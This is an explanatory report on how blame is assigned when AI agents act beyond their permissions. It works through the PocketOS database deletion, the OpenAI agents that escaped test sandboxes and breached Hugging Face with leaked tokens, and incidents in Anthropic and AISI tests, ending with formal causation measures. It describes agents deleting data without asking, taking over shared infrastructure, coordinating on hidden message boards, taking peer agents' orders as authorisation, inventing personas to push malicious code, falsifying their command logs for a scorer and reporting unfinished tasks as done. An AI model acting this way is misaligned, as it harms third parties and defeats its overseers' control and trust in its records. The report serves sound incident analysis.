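# How blame is attributed when autonomous software acts outside its granted permissions

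## What it means for software to exceed its permissions, and who could be blamed

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out its own steps towards a goal someone has given it. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, but can also search files, write and run code, log in to online services and send messages. Sometimes an agent does something nobody allowed, and someone is harmed. Blame is hard to assign because several people and firms usually contributed to the act and none of them chose it. The firm that trained the model may have foreseen the general problem. The firm that built a product around the model may have promised to prevent it. The organisation that deployed the agent gave it the means to act, and the person who typed the request started it.

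"Permission" and "responsible" each have more than one meaning, and much of the disagreement about these cases comes from confusing those meanings. A database deletion in April 2026, which both the victim and its cloud provider described at length in public, helps distinguish them.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, a small company founded by Jer Crane, makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicle records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's production database, the live one those firms depended on. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool made by Anysphere, running Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 4.6. Nearly everyone, including Crane, calls Anysphere "Cursor" too.

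Jer Crane told the story the next day on the social network X, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was doing routine work in staging, a separate environment where developers try out changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It set out to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. For this it needed an API token, a string of characters that a program presents to an online service to prove that it may act. The agent searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also be used to delete volumes. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and within nine seconds the volume was gone, along with the backups inside it.

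On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from firms that no longer had any record of their bookings. Crane's latest usable backup was three months old, so he spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data. *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News the recovery took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in touch. A Railway spokeswoman told Chandler (2026), for *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, that much of the earlier delay occurred because a support engineer thought a colleague was already handling the problem.

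Crane blamed Cursor and Railway. He wrote that Cursor advertised guardrails against destructive commands and that those guardrails failed. He judged Railway more harshly because it carried out a deletion without confirmation, kept backups in the same volume as the data, and issued tokens that were "effectively root", meaning they could authorize any operation. He put off the question of Anthropic's share of the blame. Abdelwahab replied for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, writing that the request "was authenticated" and that the API had handled it like any other. Cooper was blunter, telling ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had received a token with full permissions. ABC News also asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but Leib's article includes no response from either.

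Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether Railway's customers could limit a token's scope. Crane says they could not. Abdelwahab lists tokens that work only within a workspace, a project or a single environment, and says this one had the widest scope available. If so, Crane was wrong that a token couldn't be limited to one environment. But those options limit where a token works, and part of his complaint was that nothing limited what it could do there, so a token made for domain names could still delete a database. Abdelwahab also concedes that Railway's setup process "didn't make it obvious which one to pick".

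This kind of loss can also happen without an agent. On 13 April a Railway customer had deleted the wrong volume, and a Railway employee explained in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the API's delete command takes effect immediately and permanently, as the company's documentation stated. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard already had a 48-hour delay. After the PocketOS case, the company announced in a blog post that it had extended the delay to the API, which Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) interpreted as an admission of some culpability.

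### Four kinds of permission

Whether an agent exceeded its permissions depends on which kind of permission is meant. *Technical access* is what the agent's credentials and settings let it do. *Instructions* are what its developer, deployer and user have told it to do or not to do. *Consent* is permission from whoever owns the system or data that the agent's action involves. *Legal authority* is what the law allows, and a company's orders cannot expand it.

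At PocketOS the agent stayed within its technical access, at least if a token's powers determine that access. In *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026) argues that the agent broke its written rules but never exceeded "the access it had been handed". "Handed" overstates what PocketOS did, since it left the token within the agent's reach without knowing what the token could do. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* goes further than Brinsa and traces the loss partly to a decision to give the agent access to production. Crane describes no such decision. Granting access and leaving a token within reach may both be careless, but the second is easier to excuse.

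The breach of instructions was less clear than news coverage suggested. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, its reply quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user requested them. Git is a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume through Railway's API is not a git command, so the rule's wording didn't cover the deletion, even though its purpose clearly did. The reply also quoted an obscenely worded order never to guess, which applies more clearly. Written rules for agents, like those for people, need someone to interpret what they cover.

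PocketOS owned the data and had never consented to its deletion. Railway owned the machines, and its API carried out any request that came with a valid token. The deletion probably didn't break any law on computer access, since PocketOS's own tool destroyed PocketOS's own data. Whether anyone owed the rental firms compensation is a separate question.

An agent can also break its instructions while staying within its technical access. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's February 2026 report on the model's abilities and faults, describes tests in which the model was told to work only through a graphical interface. When the interface was broken, the model frequently ran scripts or called exposed APIs instead. Conversely, an agent can pursue exactly the task it was set but bypass a technical barrier to do it. Some of Anthropic's tests included a login wall that the model could get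 around by taking credentials without checking with the user. Opus 4.6 took opportunities of this sort slightly less often than its predecessor.

A lack of consent is easiest to see when the system belongs to a third party. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, commented on an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the gym allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the removal. The user had asked for the bookings, but neither the gym nor the other customer had agreed to what the assistant did. If the booking limit was only a rule on the gym's website, the assistant had technical access to make the bookings but lacked the gym's consent. If software enforced the limit and the assistant found a way around it, the assistant exceeded its technical access too.

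An owner's refusal does not always make an act unlawful. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop in a user's Amazon account. Before the launch, Amazon had told Perplexity that its AI products were not authorised to enter the store, according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), but the users were willing. A federal district court ordered Perplexity to stop in March 2026, and an appeals court vacated the order on 4 August (Cooley, *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026). According to Ballard Spahr (2026), the appeals judges thought Amazon unlikely to win under the federal computer-access statute because the agent was "a tool, not a person" and the user was the one who had accessed Amazon. This preliminary view of one statute leaves open whether Amazon's refusal matters in other areas of law.

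Finally, everyone concerned may agree to an act that the law forbids. Suppose a shop tells its agent to fill the shop's own website with reviews from customers who do not exist. The agent has the access, follows the instruction and touches nobody else's system. Venable's *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will* lists fabricated reviews among the risks of agents that deal with the public, and makes the general point that an agent may act within the authority it was given and still do what its principal "cannot lawfully authorize or ratify". (A principal, in law, is the person on whose behalf another acts.)

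### The parties and what each controls

It makes little sense to blame people for what they could not affect, so an inquiry should begin by establishing who controlled what. The parties below appear in almost every incident.

| Party | What it controls | In the PocketOS case |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's training, the tests before release, and what it discloses about known faults | Anthropic |
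| Application developer | Standing instructions, available tools, and the points at which the product stops for approval | Cursor |
| Deployer | Whether to use an agent at all, and which credentials, files and systems lie within its reach | PocketOS |
| Operator | Supervision while the agent runs, and the chance to halt it | PocketOS staff |
| User | The request, and how clearly it sets limits | PocketOS staff |
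| Harmed party | Often nothing; sometimes its own precautions | PocketOS, the rental firms and their customers |

Railway fits none of these rows. It neither built the agent nor put it to work, but it controlled what a valid token could do and how long a deletion took to become final. Any list of parties to a real incident probably needs to include the firm whose infrastructure the agent acts on.

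The same party can also fall in more than one row. For this case, the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists Cursor as both developer and deployer of the system, Anthropic as a developer, and Crane personally as a deployer. It lists PocketOS among both the deployers and the harmed. The rental firms had no part in building, deploying or using the agent, so they are third parties in the strict sense, but PocketOS lost data through an arrangement that was partly its own. One Railway customer blamed PocketOS's part in it, writing in a reply to sungkhum in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that others would be fine as long as they did not keep a production key "in a random file like this guy did".

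Brinsa gives a made-up case in which control is split more evenly. A user asks an agent to draft a reply to a complaint. The deployer has connected the agent to customer records and outgoing email, and the application developer has set it to send without confirmation. The agent then emails out private information. The user's request was harmless, but either firm could have prevented the leak by choosing differently, and each could point out that its own choice would have been safe enough if the other had done so. Brinsa also warns that "developer" may cover a model maker, an application company, a systems integrator and the customer's own engineers, so the word alone does little to identify who is to blame.

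Blame requires a reason to expect trouble as well as control. According to the February system card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic's staff had seen the model, when it lacked a login for the code-hosting site GitHub, search out and use a misplaced token that it was "aware belonged to a different user". In another case it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted from its user's account. Two months after the card was published, an agent running the same model found a token and deleted a database. Anthropic plainly knew of the tendency and released the model anyway, but it had also published the fact, so Cursor and, at a stretch, PocketOS could have known as well. Anthropic also reported, however, that Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than the model before it in coding tests that included wiping data volumes.

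What a deployer ought to know changes quickly. In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies from four other countries issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which advises organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access", especially to sensitive data or critical systems. PocketOS had stored a token with unrestricted permissions within its agent's reach some weeks before the guidance appeared, but a company that does so today is acting against official advice.

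### Four senses of "responsible"

Causal responsibility concerns what made a difference to the outcome. The database would have survived if the agent had not issued its command, if there had been no stray token, if the token had not carried excess powers, or if a confirmation step had been in place. Each factor was necessary, which is one reason Crane and Railway could both give true accounts but blame different culprits.

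Moral blame also requires that someone did wrong and deserves criticism for it. Crane presented the agent's reply as a confession, "the agent on the record, in writing", but it is weak evidence that the agent is morally to blame. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* includes the usual caution that such systems generate text from patterns in their training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of what they do. The rules quoted in the reply can be checked, and Crane found them consistent with Cursor's instructions and his own. The reply's explanation of why the agent acted is much harder to check.

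People sometimes blame themselves. In March 2026 the developer Alexey Grigorev published an account of a loss similar to Crane's. A different agent, Claude Code, had deleted his teaching site's production database while trying to remove duplicates it had created. Chandler reports that Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had treated destructive commands as something he could delegate. He added backups and deletion protection to his own setup but did not change the agent.

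Legal liability is a duty to compensate or exposure to a penalty. It can fall on someone who did nothing wrong, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence, and someone who did do wrong can escape it. Crane was angry at Cursor and Railway and said that he had contacted lawyers, but what either company owed him depends on contracts, the rules of negligence and how much of the loss remained after the recovery.

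There is also a duty to explain what happened, which tends to fall on whoever holds the records or has the relationship with the people harmed. PocketOS had to explain the failure to its customers even though it was also a victim. Railway had to tell PocketOS whether the data still existed, and would have had to even if it bore no blame for the deletion, but after more than 30 hours it could not. According to Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance*, the five-country guidance treats accountability as a separate category of risk, alongside excessive privileges and bad behaviour.

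### Wrong answers, misuse and hijacking

Public discussion often groups exceeded permissions with other failures. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 698 cases between October 2025 and March 2026 in which an AI system took "covert, deceptive or unrequested actions", a figure that Chandler repeats. The total cannot be used as a count of exceeded permissions, because a deceptive answer may not break any limit on what the agent is allowed to do, and an unrequested act may be one the deployer would have allowed.

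Giving a wrong answer is different from exceeding permissions. In April 2025 Cursor's customer-support bot told users about a company policy that did not exist, and Fortune described it as an AI that "went rogue". But the bot was permitted to answer support emails and did so badly. A company can still be liable for such errors, as Air Canada was for what its chatbot told a passenger. The distinction is less clear when software can act on its errors. The PocketOS agent wrote in its reply that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If that is accurate, a mistaken guess about a volume led to the unauthorised deletion.

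In misuse, the agent does something bad because its user wants it to. Anthropic's automated tests score "cooperation with human misuse" separately from harmful acts that a model takes on its own initiative. In one trial, Opus 4.6 helped with an accounting spreadsheet for what the instructions strongly implied was a criminal gang, and did nothing beyond the request. Blame in that case falls first on the user, and also on the developer if the model should have refused.

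An outsider can hijack an agent by planting instructions in a web page, an email or a tool's output that the agent will read, which engineers call prompt injection. An agent that follows these instructions may well exceed its permissions in all four senses. To the victim, the result can look the same as the agent's own mistake, but in this case the outsider intended the harm. Developers and deployers may still be at fault for leaving the agent vulnerable. During training, Anthropic saw a few cases in which Opus 4.6 encountered malicious instructions of this kind and failed to tell the user.

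## Tracing an unauthorised act back to its source

Nobody can divide the blame for an act until they know whose system did it. To trace an act, an investigator links it to a particular system, links the system to whoever owns or runs it, and then works back to the human decisions that made it possible for the system to act. At PocketOS the first two steps took no effort, because Crane knew which agent he was running and could read its output. A stranger harmed by an agent, by contrast, sees only what reached their own machines.

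Investigators rely on four kinds of evidence. Credentials, such as tokens and passwords, show whose access an agent used, but don't always identify who used it. Action logs record which commands ran and when. The instruction history contains the agent's standing rules, the request, and anything else it read that told it what to do. Recorded reasoning is the text a model generates before it acts, often called its chain of thought. A victim usually has some of the credentials and logs, while whoever ran the agent has the instructions and reasoning.

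### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had broken into part of its production systems, reached a limited set of internal datasets and taken several credentials. The company identified the intruder as "an autonomous AI agent system" and used its own AI tools to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours, but it still could not tell whose system it was. It supposed that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards had been bypassed or an unrestricted one that anybody could download. Both guesses implied a deliberate attacker, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement.

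The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, which was testing how well its models could hack. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, and switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out through previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then found Hugging Face login tokens that people had left exposed online, and used them to break into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July.

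OpenAI's technical report of 26 August describes how the company discovered its connection to the Hugging Face intrusion. On 17 July, the day after the disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged odd activity in OpenAI's research systems. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but saw no connection with Hugging Face. Responders made the connection on 20 July, when they found Hugging Face credentials among files from an account on an outside storage service that the agents had been using. OpenAI alerted Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account in its own investigation.

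The matching credentials alone proved little, since several intruders can hold the same leaked token. The server name and the storage account made coincidence much less likely. Each company had part of the evidence, so they had to compare it to establish the link.

OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, the announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model", and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's cooperation. The August report instead calls the second model a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and attributes most of the intrusion to it. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI also corrected its account in between, adding limited use of four accounts on outside services and ruling out any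 involvement of Astra, its forthcoming model. OpenAI knew within a day of the alert that the agents were probably its own, but took weeks to say accurately what they were and what else they had accessed.

### The decisions behind the escape

In May, before the breakout, agents in training runs that OpenAI meant to keep apart began leaving one another notes in the package service, and some reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that an internal team noticed both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders worked out that agents in an ExploitGym test were using the service to exchange messages and to move across the network. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July the agents' activity overwhelmed the service, and the next day staff found that agents had taken administrator-level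 control of it.

OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the known weakness, rebuilt the service, and stopped giving new research jobs a credential that many jobs had shared. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the end of the next day, agents had a new message board and had found another way onto the internet. Staff had noticed the earlier message board at least twice, but OpenAI says its existence and significance "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents.

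Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs the company missed and failed to act on. That is fair for May and June but a little harsh for July, when OpenAI did act, although it treated the problem as a broken service that needed repair. The restart seems the hardest decision to excuse, because by then the company knew that its agents would seize control of shared infrastructure to get through a test. In OpenAI's defence, the agents' second way out used different flaws from the one it had just fixed.

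OpenAI writes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In the summary it published the same day, it writes that they "should have", which goes beyond describing a missed opportunity and comes close to admitting fault.

Other decisions by OpenAI also mattered. It had trained the research prototype to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. It then gave the models 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. OpenAI was already using software to monitor the recorded reasoning in many of its training runs, but not in these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place in August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. By then, however, it had used the incident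 to improve detection of this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is weaker evidence of what it could have caught in July.

OpenAI is the only source for most of this history. At its invitation, two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days investigating on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers what the agents did and why. The agreed scope left out the activity in May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, and the way OpenAI ran its own investigation, so outsiders have checked the agents' conduct far more closely than that of the people in charge.

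OpenAI also did not publish the prompt it gave the agents (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). METR reports that OpenAI instructed each agent to use only the specified weakness and warned that any other approach would fail the test. Breaking into Hugging Face plainly violated those instructions, but without the prompt nobody else can judge how clearly OpenAI had ruled out contact with outside systems.

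### Anthropic's review and the AI Security Institute's tests

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes the company's review of 141,006 test runs. Staff began on 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic was doing attribution in reverse, starting from its records and looking for the victims. The two organisations it had managed to reach had not noticed anything.

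All three incidents involved an environment supplied by Irregular, a company that builds security tests. The machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Irregular and Anthropic, although Anthropic's prompt described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access. In one exercise, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, reaching several hundred rows of the company's data. It continued after its reasoning had identified the system as real. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, including a scanner at a security firm. In the third, an internal research model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

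Anthropic called these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay more in the set-up than in the model's behaviour. The false prompt supports that view, though Opus 4.7's four runs are evidence against it. The company also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". That is a sensible way to make repairs, but it does not establish how much of the responsibility was Irregular's.

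The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing models built by companies, which supply them under voluntary agreements, according to Country News. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through a network that disguises the origin of internet traffic, and it shut the tests down within about an hour. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise across seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious episode, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. A human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

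Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for two. Most of the actions came from one agent following a single line of attack, so the difference is weak evidence against Anthropic. AISI had itself allowed internet access, switched off the developers' safety filters, and given no instruction against approaching real people. In some runs, an error in AISI's prompt made the exercise look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI concedes that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and was too slow to revisit that judgement.

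| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who built the models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Who set the limits | OpenAI | Anthropic wrote the prompt; Irregular supplied the environment | AISI |
| Who ran the agents | OpenAI | Anthropic, with Irregular's help | AISI |
| Who was harmed or targeted | Hugging Face, account holders on other services, OpenAI itself | Three organisations, and others that ran the package | Software maintainers and other members of the public; no resulting harm found |
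| What exposed the link | Evidence from both companies matched | The developer searched old records | The tester's security alert |

Earlier in 2026 Kate Crawford, who studies AI at the University of Southern California, described a "shell game" in which designer, deployer, client and end user each leave responsibility unresolved because "we don't really know yet". *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026) applies her complaint to the AISI incident. It fits imperfectly, since within days everybody knew who had built, configured and run these agents, but how much each contribution should count remained unsettled.

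All three accounts come from organisations investigating themselves. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that some commentators suspected the two developers of a stunt to show off how powerful their products were. Hugging Face's disclosure is the best evidence against this in OpenAI's case, because Hugging Face, the victim, had logged the intrusion before it knew who was behind it.

### Where the trail breaks

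A credential identifies an account, and many agents can use the same account. Many research jobs originally used one shared credential with OpenAI's package service, so the credential could show that some agent had acted but not which one. At Hugging Face, the agents used other people's tokens, so a record of account names alone would have pointed to people whose only involvement was leaving a token exposed.

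METR had to identify agents by what they wrote. The agents had named themselves on the message board, and METR at first took one name, PHASEONE, for a stage in a project. It learned on its third visit that this was an agent. To check its coverage, METR picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection of about 1,300 transcripts had written well over 95% of the board's messages. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

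Instructions were harder to trace because agents were giving them to one another. While it was active, one coordinating agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board, and its recipients often passed work on. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received assignments that led back to the coordinating agent. In one exchange that OpenAI published, an agent wrote in its reasoning, "We should not do unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead.

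No human had authorised this. Such instructions ultimately trace back to an agent stuck on a test question. People are still part of the causal chain, since OpenAI wrote or chose the questions and had trained its models to work together. One OpenAI researcher suggested to METR that this training might explain why agents took orders from their peers so readily.

The logs also had gaps. METR's transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so METR had to reconstruct them. Many transcripts had lost small parts when the agents' virtual machines reset. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified some of the record of their own commands because they expected an automated scorer to read it. The falsifications METR found were small and obvious experiments, but it could not rule out more skilful ones. Because an agent may be able to alter its own log, records kept by a separate system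 that the agent cannot reach are much more reliable.

### What recorded reasoning can prove

The most quoted records from the Hugging Face incident are the agents' own reasoning. One agent described the activity as "attacking third-party HF using leaked token, potentially outside intended scope", and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." It then noted that the goal was still to find a solution. Other agents refused to take part, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". When the attack began, 533 agents were active on the board, and METR estimates that over 90% of them joined in.

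These passages are better evidence than the PocketOS agent's "confession" because the models produced them before or during the act, not in reply to an angry customer. METR also found that agents tried to falsify their commands but not their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to look at it. The passages show that the models could recognise the limit, so it is difficult to blame the intrusion on a model that couldn't tell Hugging Face from its test.

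They are weaker evidence of why an agent acted. OpenAI and METR drew on overlapping records and stressed different motives. OpenAI calls the search for solutions online a primary driver of the incident, while METR thinks the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, since they had already found a way to produce the flags. (OpenAI also describes this preoccupation with the scorer, so the disagreement is partly one of emphasis.)

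The Mythos 5 run in Anthropic's review shows the same difficulty in a single agent. Early on, the agent reasoned that publishing the package was "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it was using gave the year as 2026. This conclusion may have caused the agent to continue, or it may equally have been a rationalisation for something the agent was going to do anyway. The transcript does not contain enough evidence to tell which. AISI reports similar doubt about when its agents took their targets to be real.

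### Automated failure attribution

Transcripts on this scale are too long for people to read, so researchers have tried to automate the search for the agent and the step at fault. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work together. Human annotators marked the responsible agent in each log and the decisive error, defined as the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. The best method identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Models have improved greatly since, so these figures are best treated as a historical baseline. The logs also recorded ordinary task failures, in which nobody was trying to hide anything.

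METR's more recent investigation reports no overall accuracy score. METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts and select passages for people to check. One of these agents missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. An automated search for falsified commands found 96 transcripts but missed the falsifications by the agent that had started the message board.

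An attacking agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, under a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst failed to make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the concern might be overstated because the other agents on the board had approved the attacker's actions. The second analyst mistook this approval for authorisation, which none of those agents had the power to give.

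The analysis also had a possible conflict of interest, because GPT-5.6 Sol had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR found no sign that the automated analysis was deliberately misleading, but it was not confident it would have noticed. It also judged that people could not have done the same work in the time available. Automated analysis is probably good enough to help an investigator decide where to look, but a person should read the passages behind any finding that could lose somebody a job or a lawsuit.

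### Agent identity and delegation records

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when several people can give an agent orders. Over two weeks, twenty researchers tried to trip up agents that had email accounts, chat access and wide control over their own machines. The paper distinguishes the owner, who sets an agent up and can change its permissions, from the provider, which supplies the model, and from non-owners, who can talk to the agent but have no authority over it. Agents obeyed non-owners and fell for people impersonating their owners. Some reported finishing tasks when the state of the system showed they had not.

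The study uses "responsibility" only for the accountability of people and institutions, and doesn't claim that an agent is a moral agent. This definition doesn't settle which person or institution is responsible. When an agent obeys a stranger, responsibility could fall on the stranger who made the request, the owner who left the agent open to it, and the provider that trained the model to comply. The study treats the division of responsibility among such parties as unresolved, and calls on lawyers and policymakers to address it.

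Shapira and colleagues warn against confusing displayed identity with verified authority, because a name in a chat window doesn't prove who is typing. The agents they studied could also rewrite their own instruction files, so an investigator who read those files after an incident might find rules that were not in force when it happened. A sound record would keep every version of the instructions and note who made each change.

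Proposals for agent identity are meant to make agents' actions traceable from the start. The US standards agency NIST made agent identity and authorisation priorities of an initiative it announced in February 2026. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes extending the login standards that websites already use, so that an agent has its own credential, linked to the person who delegated the task and the limits that person set. A service could then check whose agent it was dealing with and what the agent was allowed to do, and keep a record of both.

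A credential of that kind might have stopped the deletion at PocketOS if Railway's system had checked the limits attached to it. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because OpenAI's agents used tokens stolen from other people and didn't need to present their own. Identity schemes can trace only the agents that use them. To trace the rest, a service would have to block all software that doesn't identify itself, including much harmless software that people use every day.

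## Measuring each party's causal share

An unauthorised act rarely has a single cause. The PocketOS deletion needed the agent's command, an overpowered token and a missing confirmation step, so it had at least three. Anyone apportioning blame also wants to know whether one contribution mattered more than another, and by how much. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formulas for measuring this that are simple enough to work by hand on a small example.

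### The but-for test

Courts in the English-speaking world usually begin with the but-for test, under which an act is a cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* calls this by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in both criminal law and tort, the law of compensation for wrongs. In Bostock v. Clayton County (2020), an employment discrimination case, the US Supreme Court described the test as an instruction to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock*). The Court also stressed that one event can have several but-for causes, as *The Coming Causation Revolution in Employment Discrimination Litigation* points out.

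The test therefore doesn't help us choose among the command, the token and the missing confirmation, because all three pass it. Crane's decision to found PocketOS also passes. Courts exclude causes like that with a second requirement, proximate cause, which is less clearly defined but rules out causes that are too remote or that led to the harm through a highly unusual chain of events.

The but-for test has a worse problem when a harm has a backup cause. Suppose a company and its contractor each issue a credential that can delete a database, and each leaves it within an agent's reach. The agent then issues a command that deletes the database. Either credential would have been enough without the other, so by the but-for test neither caused the deletion, and only the command did.

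Courts don't accept this result for positive acts. If two culpable people each do something sufficient for a harm, both are liable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. But when two parties each fail to act, and either failure was enough for the harm, courts mostly hold nobody liable, even where each party had a legal duty to act. For example, stopping a deletion might take both an alert from the cloud provider and an employee on duty to read it. If both are missing, each absence is enough for the loss. Since a missing check is a failure to act, a careless provider could escape liability because its customer was also careless.

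### Degree of responsibility and degree of blame

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern replace the yes-or-no test with a measure of how close a factor came to being decisive. A factor counts as a cause if the outcome would have depended on it under some set of changes to the other factors (further conditions exclude spurious cases). Its degree of responsibility is 0 if it is not a cause, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of changes needed.

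Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each supporter's vote is already decisive, so k is 0 and each supporter scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people must change their votes before any one supporter's vote is decisive, so each supporter scores 1/6.

In the two-credential case, the agent's command scores 1 because the deletion depends on it as things stand. The company's credential scores 1/2 because the deletion would depend on it only after one change, the removal of the contractor's credential. The contractor's credential scores 1/2 for the same reason. These scores add up to 2, so they shouldn't be read as shares of a total. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for the measure.

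The measure gives very low scores when many agents duplicate one another. If any one of the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face could have carried out the attack alone, each scores about 1/700. OpenAI's decision to restart the tests on 7 July would still score 1, because the attack would not have happened without it.

To calculate a party's degree of responsibility, an analyst must know all the relevant facts. Degree of blame depends on what the party believed before acting. It is the party's expected degree of responsibility, which the analyst calculates by multiplying the party's responsibility in each situation it thought possible by the probability it gave that situation, then adding the results. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle holds a live bullet, the marksman with that rifle has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have 0. If none of them knows who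 has the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the company assigned a probability of 0.2 to the situation that arose, and zero to any other in which its credential mattered. Its degree of blame is 0.2 × 1/2, or 0.1. If it had also assigned a probability of 0.3 to the agent attempting a deletion when the contractor had issued nothing, a situation in which the company's credential would be decisive, its degree of blame would rise to 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4. The command's degree of blame can't be calculated until somebody decides whether to use the agent's beliefs or those of the people who deployed it.

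### The cost of acting differently

People also excuse those who could have prevented a harm only at great cost. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, give the example of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice made all the difference to whether Tom died, but few would blame him. Their degree of blameworthiness compares what a party did with something else it could have done:

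blameworthiness = (increase in the probability of harm) × (N − extra cost of the alternative) / N

The number N sets how much weight cost receives, and it must be larger than the cost of any available act. When N is very large, cost hardly matters. If the alternative would have cost no more than the act taken, the extra cost counts as zero. A party's overall score is its highest score against any alternative.

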